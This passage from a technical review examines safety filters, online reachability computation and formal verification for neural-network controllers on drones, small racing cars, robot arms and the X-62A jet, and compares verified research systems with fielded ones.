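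Delay is more serious. Harms and colleagues added a 0.1-second delay to their simulations to represent the time the drone takes to tilt. The collision rate rose from 2.2 to 5.0 per cent in rooms with three pillars and from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent in rooms with ten. Singletary and colleagues include the flight controller's response and delay in the model that predicts the backup manoeuvre, so their filter starts braking earlier.

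Sometimes no allowed command satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. This can happen because the barrier doesn't account for the motors' limits, or because the filter has to satisfy several barriers at once. For example, the drone may have to accelerate right to avoid one obstacle and left to avoid another. Liu and colleagues' filter has a separate barrier for each obstacle, whereas So and colleagues train one function for all the constraints. If h is exact, π always provides a command that satisfies them all.

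Harms and colleagues allow their filter to break the barrier condition at a high penalty. The drone therefore always receives a command, but the safety proof doesn't cover commands that break the condition, and these occur exactly when the drone most needs the filter. Singletary and colleagues' method can always find a command because its backup manoeuvre is already within the motors' limits.

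## Computing reachable sets on the robot while it moves

Singletary and colleagues' racing drone simulated one backup manoeuvre at every step, starting from its measured state. A single simulated run can miss a collision if the measurement is slightly wrong or a gust arrives, whereas a reachable set allows for both. Offline proofs use reachable sets computed before the robot runs, but some researchers have the robot compute them several times a second as it moves, to decide whether its next command is safe.

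### What changes on board

An offline proof has to cover every state the robot might start from. A calculation done on the robot as it moves only has to start from the current state estimate and its possible error. The horizon can be as short as a second because the computer will soon repeat the calculation. The calculation also uses the obstacles the robot detects now, whereas an offline proof might use the walls of one particular hallway.

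Even crude methods become useful when they have so few starting states to cover. The method that treats position and command as unrelated did badly in the lane-keeping example, but if the car starts within 2 centimetres of the centre line, the same method bounds its position after one second to within about 13 centimetres of the line.

The drawback is that the check says nothing about what happens after the horizon. Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a wall and can brake at a. A check that looks T seconds ahead fails once the wall is closer than vT. The car needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the warning comes in time only if

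T ≥ v/(2a),

plus the time between checks. At 1.5 metres per second with brakes of 1.5 metres per second squared, T must be at least half a second. This argument covers one wall and a car that brakes in a straight line. In general, someone has to prove that a safe manoeuvre is still available whenever a check fails. The robot-arm shields do this by checking a complete stop before each movement.

The calculation also requires an assumption about the commands the network will send during the horizon. The simplest assumption is that the current command stays fixed. The network can then be any size, because the calculation uses only its latest output. But a car approaching a bend will often fail this check, because driving straight for another second would take it into the wall, even if the network is about to turn. The alternative is to pass the reachable set through the network at every future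 step, as the offline proofs do. This avoids the false alarm but requires a model of what the sensors will measure.

### Boxes refined until a deadline

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, held the command fixed. They used the F1/10 car and the same kind of bicycle model as the offline lidar proofs. In their design, called a simplex architecture, an unverified controller drives until a check fails, and then a simpler safety controller takes over. The controllers run 20 times a second, and each cycle works like this:

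1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A program computes boxes that contain every position the car could reach in the next second while holding that command. It starts with ten time steps.
3. It looks for overlaps with the track walls, the obstacles and the predicted positions of other cars.
4. It halves the time step, which tightens the boxes, and repeats the check for as long as it expects to finish within 25 milliseconds.
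5. If the last completed check found no overlap, the car carries out the command. Otherwise the safety controller drives until the main controller has proposed safe commands for 1.5 seconds.

Every round produces a valid over-approximation of the reachable set, so stopping early can cause false alarms but never causes an unsafe case to be reported as safe. Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon by measuring how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

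They tried three main controllers in simulation: a camera network trained to copy a path follower, the path follower itself, and a program that steers towards the widest gap. Each drove five one-minute runs in twelve settings, with two or three cars on the track, three speeds, and obstacles present or absent. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, with switching |
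| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Switching clearly helped the first two. Musau and colleagues write that it also reduced collisions for the gap follower, but the gap follower's total rose. All ten of its collisions with switching happened with two cars at 0.5 metres per second, a setting in which it had none without switching. The safety controller may be the cause. It is a cautious gap follower that drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops within half a metre of an obstacle, while the other cars drive at 0.5, so one of them could hit it from behind. That does not explain why the gap follower had no collisions at higher speeds. It is also odd that all 22 collisions with switching happened with two cars on the track and none with three.

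Some of the improvement came from driving slowly. At 1.5 metres per second, the check accepted only 19 to 38 per cent of the camera network's commands, depending on the setting. In later runs, the group eliminated every collision by looking much further ahead, but the safety controller drove far more of the time. The group did not verify the safety controller, so the check may reject a command when it is already too late to avoid a collision.

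### When another car turns

Musau and colleagues assume that each opponent keeps its present speed and direction for the next second. This is reasonable for slow cars. By the bicycle model, a car moving at 0.5 metres per second that turns its wheels 24 degrees ends up about 12 centimetres to the side of its predicted position after one second. At 1.5 metres per second, the sideways error is 92 centimetres, nearly half the width of the group's real track.

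The safer assumption, also used for people in the arm shields, is that the opponent could go anywhere within reach. At 1.5 metres per second, the opponent could be anywhere in a circle 3 metres across after one second. The track is about 2 metres wide, so the car could never overtake. A compromise is to allow a range of speeds and directions for each opponent. When Musau and colleagues tried this, the camera network was in control somewhat less of the time, but the change mattered only when another car was close.

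### What the car's own computer could do

The group also ran the check on the real car's computer, a Jetson TX2. With a 25-millisecond budget, the check took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed at most 0.03 per cent of its deadlines. With a 10-millisecond budget, it missed up to 1.6 per cent. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which can't guarantee that a program finishes on time.

The short average is partly a bad sign, because each round ends as soon as the program finds an overlap, and it found them constantly on the narrow real track. The hardware tests show that a small onboard computer can run the check, but all the collision counts come from simulation.

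Uncertainty about the car makes false alarms more common. In simulation, the camera network drove 80 per cent of the time when the positions and the model were exact. Its share fell to 38 per cent when the model's parameters could vary by 45 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent when the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors.

### A drone that learns how much the air disturbs it

Measuring the disturbance during flight can reduce false alarms. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a Crazyflie through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air from the rotors bounces off the walls. During the flight, a network learned to copy a conventional controller, which took over whenever the check rejected the network's command.

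At each step, the program subtracts the modelled motion from the measured motion to find the disturbance. A regression model then predicts the mean and spread of the disturbance over the next few steps, and the check allows for three standard deviations either side of the mean.

The program represents reachable sets as zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched and slanted:

c + Gξ, with every entry of ξ between −1 and 1.

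If the drone's model is linear, each step multiplies c and G by a matrix, shifts c to account for the command, and adds columns to G for the disturbance, so the computation is fast.

A command passes if the forward reachable set touches no obstacle and the drone could return to its present state from anywhere in that set. The second condition is meant to provide safety beyond the horizon, since a drone that starts safe and can always go back should never become trapped. But the condition shows only that some series of commands would bring the drone back. The fallback controller does not compute that series, and its design assumes there is no disturbance.

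In five flights with each version, the check accepted 63 per cent of the network's commands in the canyon when it used the learned bounds and 25 per cent when it used worst-case bounds fixed in advance. These figures don't measure how many crashes the check prevented. The flights were also slow, with the drone's target moving through the canyon in 5-centimetre steps at least ten seconds apart.

The disturbance can exceed the learned bound. Even if the disturbance follows a normal distribution and the prediction is right, 0.27 per cent of values on each axis fall outside three standard deviations, or about one every seven seconds at 50 steps a second. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say the method suits wind gusts but not a sudden push by a person.

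### Working backwards from a collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a collision, whereas the methods above work forwards from the robot. It computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which the worst allowed disturbance can force a collision within a given time, however well the robot steers.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative value inside the unsafe set. Let V_k(x) be the smallest such distance over the next k steps if the robot steers as well as possible against the worst disturbance. Then V₀ = ℓ, and

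V_k₊₁(x) = min( ℓ(x), max_u min_d V_k(f(x, u, d)) ),

where u is the command and d the disturbance. The tube contains every state with V(x) ≤ 0. In continuous time, with τ as the length of the look-ahead, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂V/∂τ = min( 0, max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) ).

DeepReach trains its networks to satisfy this equation. A filter based on V does not need predictions of the controller's future commands. It can pass the controller's commands through unchanged until the robot is about to enter the tube, then apply the command that keeps V highest.

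The tube depends on the disturbance bound, so it helps to recompute the tube when conditions change. For example, if a tailwind weakens a drone's braking, a filter using the tube for still air starts braking too late.

Engineers usually solve the equation on a grid of states before the robot sets off. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver fast enough to repeat the calculation during operation. They timed it on a workstation's graphics processor and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots:

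| Problem | State variables | Grid points per axis | Jetson Thor | Workstation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle drifting in a constant wind | 2 | 200 | 19 ms | 7 ms |
| Vehicle drifting in a wind that varies by place | 2 | 200 | 37 ms | 14 ms |
| One vehicle pursuing another | 3 | 51 | 29 ms | 9 ms |
| The same pursuit on a finer grid | 3 | 101 | 355 ms | 102 ms |
| Pursuit with a fourth variable | 4 | 31 | 54 ms | 16 ms |

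Four variables are about the limit for computing reachable sets on the robot while it moves. The four-variable grid has 31 points per axis, so if one axis covers 10 metres, its points are 33 centimetres apart. With 51 points per axis, the same problem took 222 milliseconds on the workstation. A quadrotor with twelve variables would need 3 × 10²⁰ points in total at 51 points per axis.

The result is also an approximation that may not contain the whole tube, so a filter that relies on it needs a margin around it. With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's tube for the four-variable problem was about 7 per cent smaller than the one from a standard solver. The two agreed to within 0.6 per cent once both treated the grid edges and numerical smoothing in the same way.

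No physical robot moved in these tests. In the one demonstration with a fleet, six simulated quadcopters fought wildfires, and the solver computed which one could reach each place first in a changing wind. The Jetson took about 10 milliseconds for each update. Weekly and Bayen leave testing the solver as a safety filter to future work.

### A learned value function on a small car

A neural network can store V for systems that are too large for a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trains backwards through time in short windows, starting at the end of the horizon, where V equals the known function ℓ. Once the network for one window is accurate, the researchers freeze it and use it as the starting point for the preceding window.

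In the test, a simulated quadrotor with thirteen state variables had to pass through a gate. After a sampled check allowing 1 per cent of failures, the learned safe set still covered 3.7 per cent of the states, while the earlier method that combines DeepReach with MPC left no safe states. Coverage is low because most random starting states lead to a violation whatever the drone does.

For racing, the network takes a 128 by 128 image of the track around the car, along with the car's speed, steering and slip. The hard computation happens in training, so the filter only has to evaluate V while the car is driving. It predicts the next state for each of a batch of commands and keeps the commands for which V does not fall too fast. It then picks the one closest to the racing controller's command. If none qualifies, a learned recovery policy takes over, but there is no proof that it will succeed.

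In simulation, the filtered car had no collisions in its 40-second trials, at average speeds above 9 metres per second, even on tracks that were not in the training data. Without the filter, about half of the trials ended in a collision. Feng and colleagues then put the filter on a real car that can reach 1.5 metres per second. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision. Without it, the controller followed the racing line at full speed, and the car collided three times in the first lap.

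These laps are good evidence that the learned V is useful outside the simulator, but the car relied on equipment that was not on board. Motion-capture cameras located it because its own lidar was too slow, and a laptop ran the filter and sent commands over WiFi. The car also mapped the track in a slow first lap, so these laps did not test whether the filter would react to a new obstacle.

### Enclosing the network's future decisions

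Shen and Chou (2026) introduced DiffReach in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. It recomputes bounds on the network's command at each control step instead of assuming that the command stays fixed. Like the offline tool CROWN-Reach, it combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network.

DiffReach is fast because it keeps its Taylor models simple. Ordinary Taylor models can contain a large and changing number of polynomial terms. DiffReach keeps only linear terms, with an optional second-order correction that involves time, and puts everything else in the error interval. Every set then takes the same amount of memory, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

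On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics processor, DiffReach computed reachable sets in 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with twelve variables and 0.20 seconds for six linked quadrotors with 72 variables. The six-quadrotor test covered two seconds of motion, and its computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The offline quadrotor proofs took much longer, but they covered a longer flight, and their starting ranges for position and velocity were eight times as wide.

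Reachable sets remain difficult to compute over long horizons. When Shen and Chou made the horizon five times as long for a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed sets grew without limit in 42 per cent of cases. Splitting each start set into eight parts reduced this to 24 per cent.

They also built a planner that computes a reachable set for each plan it considers and penalises, but does not rule out, plans whose sets touch an obstacle. The planner predicts motion with a learned model, so its guarantees hold only for that model, as they did for Dai and colleagues' quadrotor. Shen and Chou suggest adding a measured error bound to the sets.

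In the only hardware demonstration, a Kuka arm pushed a T-shaped block while the planner ran about ten times a second. The planner computed how fixed sequences of commands would affect the block, so the demonstration did not test DiffReach's bounds on a network's future decisions. Shen and Chou do not report a success rate for the arm.

### Where the computing was done

| Work | Computer that ran the check or solver | Physical test |
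| --- | --- | --- |
| Musau and colleagues | Jetson TX2 on the car | Timing runs, with collisions counted only in simulation |
| Hadjiloizou and colleagues | Computer beside the drone | Ten canyon flights |
| Weekly and Bayen | Jetson Thor and a workstation | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Laptop beside the car | Ten laps |
| Shen and Chou | Desktop graphics processor | One arm demonstration, with quadrotors only in simulation |

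The robot keeps moving while the computer calculates, wherever the computer is. Calculation and WiFi together delayed Feng and colleagues' commands by about 50 milliseconds, during which the car travels 7.5 centimetres at its top speed. At the 10 metres per second allowed in the simulated races, it would travel half a metre. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in the 0.14 seconds DiffReach takes to compute. A sound check therefore has to start from every state the robot could be in when the new command takes effect. A longer delay makes this set of states larger, which reduces the benefit of starting from the current state estimate.

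## How far verified controllers are from robots in use

Learned controllers have won a drone race and flown a fighter jet in tests, and a popular open-source autopilot includes one. None of their makers reports a formal proof about the network. The makers rely on testing, limits to where and how the machine operates, and a person or conventional controller that can take over.

### Learned controllers in use

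In April 2025, a drone flown by neural networks from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) describes the race as the first international competition in which an autonomous drone beat human champions. The agency first developed this type of control network for spacecraft.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that uses two neural networks. One finds the gates in images from a single camera. A filter combines their positions with accelerometer and gyroscope readings to estimate the drone's state. The second network, with three layers of 64 neurons, turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The drone flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reaching 28 metres per second.

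The evidence that the drone would finish came from simulated and real flights. The team trained several control networks, some faster and some more reliable. The most reliable succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88.4 per cent), and the one that won the time trial succeeded in five of seven. In simulation, with the drone's parameters varied by up to 30 per cent, each network succeeded in about 90 per cent of flights. The simulations predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because they left out errors in the vision-based state estimate.

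Version 1.17 of PX4, autopilot software that runs on many kinds of drone, includes a flight mode in which a neural network replaces the usual chain of controllers. PX4's developers say the mode is for research and bench testing, and pilots can switch back to the conventional controllers at any time. According to PX4's *Neural Networks* page, the network receives 15 numbers describing the drone's position error, orientation, velocity and turning rates, and outputs four motor forces. It has two layers of 64 and 32 neurons, according to Bild's *PX4 Gets a Neural Upgrade*.

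A second module, planned for version 1.18, runs a network with 2,084 parameters that adapts to different quadrotors without retraining. PX4's *RAPTOR* page reports tests on more than ten kinds of drone, without a crash. It advises pilots to run the network for only a split second at first, and to begin with a dead man's switch, a sprung button that returns the drone to a conventional mode when released. In *RAPTOR* (2025), the drone recovered from a poke that tilted it more than 90 degrees, and it followed a path with four different propellers. No quadrotor proof covers disturbances like these, and a few demonstrations don't establish a failure rate. *VLN on the Fly* (2026) already uses the network, without retraining, in a drone that follows language instructions. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page labels both modules experimental.

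In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) flew a quadrotor that has no separate state estimate for navigation. Its network receives the current camera image, a photograph taken from the place it should reach, and its own last command. It outputs a thrust and three turning rates, which a conventional inner loop carries out. Success required coming within 15 centimetres of the target, and the quadrotor succeeded in 21 of 25 flights (84 per cent) in an unfamiliar indoor arena. At 95 per cent confidence, this result supports a success rate of at least 67 per cent. Of 1,000 simulated flights, 82.3 per cent succeeded and 8.9 per cent ended in a crash. The group reports no assurance other than testing.

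Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, raced a small F1TENTH car controlled by a neural network. On a 17-metre track, the network's best lap was 0.078 seconds faster than model predictive control's and 0.286 seconds faster than an expert human's. As evidence of safety, they counted crashes and measured how far the car left the track.

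Walking robots often need a separate network to move their legs. In one simulation in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), such a network updates the joint targets 50 times a second on a four-legged Unitree GO2. Corsi, Kim and Fox assume that the network always completes the commanded movement, so their safety analysis covers where the robot walks but not whether it falls. They also note that the vision-language-action models now used for manipulation have no formal guarantees. The shield that Römer and colleagues tested on a real arm does not verify the policy itself.

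The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter that software can fly. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports eight flights in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another jet 27 times. The Air Force is also preparing more aircraft for AI agents. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that their piloted flights and autonomy tests had recently begun.

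Several precautions protect flights on the X-62A. Developers first run their agents in software, then in simulations that include the flight hardware, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural controller, requires good visibility, altitude limits and scenarios the team has already simulated. In recent missile-evasion tests, pilots on board stood by to take over, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says the April 2026 tests included safety rules to keep the aircraft within set limits, but mentions no proof.

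A filter with a mathematical guarantee has flown on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used the same blending method as the box for racing drones, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre. The filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but the pilot was a human and not a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier filter around a neural controller for the same aircraft, but only in simulation.

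### Verified and fielded systems compared

In the table, the time covered is the time span of the proof for the first three systems and the extent of the reported use or trials for the others.

| System | Control network | Input | State variables | Time covered | Surroundings | Who tested it against reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified racing car, Ivanov and colleagues | 2 layers of 64 or 128 neurons | 21 or 41 lidar rays | 4 | 7 s | One hallway corner | The same group |
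| Verified quadrotor, Huang and colleagues | 3 layers of 64 | Exact state | 12 | 5 s | Still air | Nobody |
| Verified taxiing, Katz and colleagues | Small image network | 8 × 16 grey image | 2 | Unlimited | 200 m of simulated runway | Nobody |
| Race drone, Bahnam and colleagues | 3 layers of 64 | State estimated from camera and motion sensors | At least 12 | Two laps, about 17 s | Competition hall | The team, in an independently run race |
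| PX4 neural mode, Bild | Layers of 64 and 32 | Estimated state | At least 12 | No set limit | Wherever the pilot flies | Developers and users |
| RAPTOR, PX4 | 2,084 parameters, with memory | Estimated state | At least 12, plus memory | No set limit | Tests included winds of 5 m/s | Developers and users |
| Image-driven quadrotor, Nascivera and colleagues | Large image network, with memory | Two 224 × 224 images and last command | At least 12, plus memory | 25 short flights | Indoor arena | The same group |
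| Racing car, Czechmanowski and colleagues | 2 layers of 256 | Motion-capture state and track ahead | 8 | 20 laps per network | One 17 m track | The same group |
| X-62A, Lockheed Martin | Not published | Live infrared data | Not published | 27 intercepts | Military test flights | Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin |

The race drone's control network has the same number of layers and neurons as the one in the quadrotor benchmark that CORA's developers verified in 33 seconds, so network size does not explain why nobody has verified the drone. RAPTOR's network is even smaller, although a proof would also have to track its memory from one step to the next.

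The tasks differ much more than the networks do. The benchmark quadrotor climbs 1 metre and makes 50 decisions from exact measurements. The race drone makes about 8,000 decisions in two laps, using an estimate that depends on a second, unverified network. Input size is also a problem for the image-driven quadrotor, because a single colour image contains 150,528 numbers, compared with 128 in the input to the verified taxiing network.

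The race was also a harder test of the drone's model than most laboratory trials. The organisers supplied the drone and the track and did not let teams measure the track precisely. In most of the verified work, the people who wrote the model either chose how to test it themselves or did not test it.

### Which part of the robot needs a proof

One view is that a proof has to cover the whole policy. Manganaris and colleagues point out that robots doing open-ended tasks among people need more assurance than other robots, but that the complexity that makes them capable also makes assurance harder to obtain. A proof about a filter can't provide all of this assurance, because it covers only hazards that the filter can detect. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts a glass too near the edge of a table, which a distance sensor would not reveal.

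Others argue that only a small safety component needs a proof. Corsi and colleagues designed the FEARL system on this principle. A large network reduces an image and an instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A second network, with two layers of 32 neurons, takes these numbers and 11 lidar distances and chooses whether to drive forwards, turn left or turn right.

The verifier checks only the small network, but it considers every list that the large one could send. The rules are simple, such as that the robot must not drive forwards when the middle lidar rays show an obstacle within 20 centimetres. As in Amir and colleagues' tests of the Turtlebot, each check covers one decision and includes no equations of motion. Where the verifier can't certify the network, a shield checks each action against the rules while the robot runs and replaces any action that breaks them.

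In simulation, the shield eliminated violations. With SmolVLA as the large network, it replaced only 1.1 per cent of actions, but the success rate fell from 80 to 68 per cent.

For a real Stretch robot, a wheeled machine with an arm, the verifier certified 77.1 per cent of the small network's input domain. That figure overstates the protection, because in about 47 per cent of the domain all 11 distances exceed 20 centimetres and no rule applies. Among inputs with something within 20 centimetres, the certified share could therefore be as low as 57 per cent.

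The certificate is also statistical, because the verifier tests random points. The group allowed up to 0.5 per cent of the certified region to break a rule, with 97.6 per cent confidence that the true share is within this limit. Their bound on violations in use multiplies the limit by a measure of how often the robot returns to the same inputs. If some inputs occur 100 times as often as they would if inputs were evenly spread, the bound allows violations in up to 39 per cent of steps. The real rate is probably far lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

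### What 18 runs can show

The Stretch drove in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, it reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it also reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs, but it collided in 5 (27.8 per cent). If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance of all five collisions falling in the unshielded runs, so the shield very probably helped. But 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent with the shield, at 95 per cent confidence.

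The comparison also shows that FEARL's shield prevented the collisions, because the same small network hit things without it. The shield's rules are so simple that a program could check them at every step without any certificate. Here the certificate mainly helps by showing where the shield might change the robot's behaviour. Corsi and colleagues argue that it could also save time on robots with continuous commands and many constraints, where finding a safe replacement command is slow.

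The paper states that the guarantee carries over to the real robot as long as its safety sensors are properly calibrated. But even a perfectly calibrated lidar can lose beams. When a ray has no valid reading, the software enters 3 metres, the maximum, so the shield treats the lost beam as open space. Reflective surfaces caused this fault in the racing car's hallway.

The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If somebody steps to within 10 centimetres of the robot, in front of a ray that had read 3 metres, a five-scan average stays above 20 centimetres until the fifth scan, almost half a second later. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the robot could cover the 10 centimetres in that time.

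The rules can also leave the robot with no permitted move. If it faces a flat wall 15 centimetres away, the rules forbid driving forwards and turning in either direction, and the robot has no command to stop or reverse. It can reach this position without breaking a rule, because one forward step covers up to 6 centimetres. The arm shields avoid this problem by keeping a checked stop available.

Separating the safety module from the rest did help in one run, when the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position. The robot still avoided the obstacles because the shield uses only the lidar. FEARL therefore supports the second view for hazards that a reliable sensor can measure directly, but the guarantee depends on the sensor and on well-chosen rules.

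### The case for testing

The third view is that statistical testing is the practical standard, and most makers of the fielded systems do use it. A test on the real machine covers the whole policy and needs no equations for the motors, sensors or air.

Corsi and colleagues argue that testing can't establish the reliability that very risk-sensitive systems need, such as 99.999 per cent. Demonstrating that level with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460,000 runs without a failure. The Delft team's most reliable network took about 23 seconds to complete the course, so that many runs would take four months of continuous flying.

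Testing is a reasonable standard for a racing drone, since a crash means only a lost heat and some broken propellers. Testing is a poor standard for an arm working beside people unless a shield prevents the worst outcomes. The first view is right that recognising hazards like the badly placed glass takes more than a distance sensor, but nobody has yet verified a policy large enough to recognise them.

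### Obstacles to proving more

Real sensors fail in ways that are hard to model. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the race drone's accelerometers past their 16 g limit, and the resulting large errors in the state estimate caused both crashes of the network that won the time trial. In ten recorded flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images. The image-driven quadrotor dropped 30.5 per cent of its video frames. A proof that assumes an exact state covers none of these flights. The Delft team solved the accelerometer problem by replacing the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone, so the state estimate now also depends on that model.

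Plant models are also wrong, sometimes by more than a generous error allowance. During the race drone's fastest lap, the forces on it sometimes differed from the model's predictions by more than 30 per cent. A proof that allowed for errors of up to 30 per cent would not have covered that lap, although the drone completed it. The F-16 filter models the aircraft as a point mass in still air. In that model, limiting the commanded g-load keeps the actual load within the limit. In flight, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

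A robot's surroundings can change after its controller is verified. The Delft drone could not detect other drones, and it flew into one when four raced together. In January 2026, a human pilot beat a different team's autonomous drone by five heats to four. A researcher from that team said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and a nearby drone can disturb the sensors (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). A proof that assumed an empty hall with fixed lighting would not have applied to that final.

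A software update can void a proof, because the proof covers one particular set of network weights. The Delft team adjusted its network between runs in the final tournament, and its fastest network was a retrained version of an earlier one. RAPTOR's users can upload a new network without replacing the rest of the autopilot. Engineers could repeat a 33-second proof after every change, but not one that takes years of computing. With FEARL, engineers can replace the large network without repeating the proof, as long as the small network stays the same and the new network's outputs remain between −1 and 1.

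The remaining obstacle is the time and labour that verification takes, and computing is only part of it. FEARL's simulated robots took between 25 and 55 minutes to verify. Verifying the racing car's four turns took four years on a single core, but an 80-core machine could do the same work in about 18 days. Lockheed Martin spent three months integrating its agents with the X-62A and testing them on the ground, so an 18-day computation could fit into such a project. The modelling would take skilled people much longer, and somebody would have to check the model again whenever the machine or its surroundings changed.

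Robustness also reduces performance. When Czechmanowski and colleagues trained their car for a wider range of tyre grip, it spent less time off the track but lapped more slowly. A racing team has little reason to accept slower laps to get a proof.
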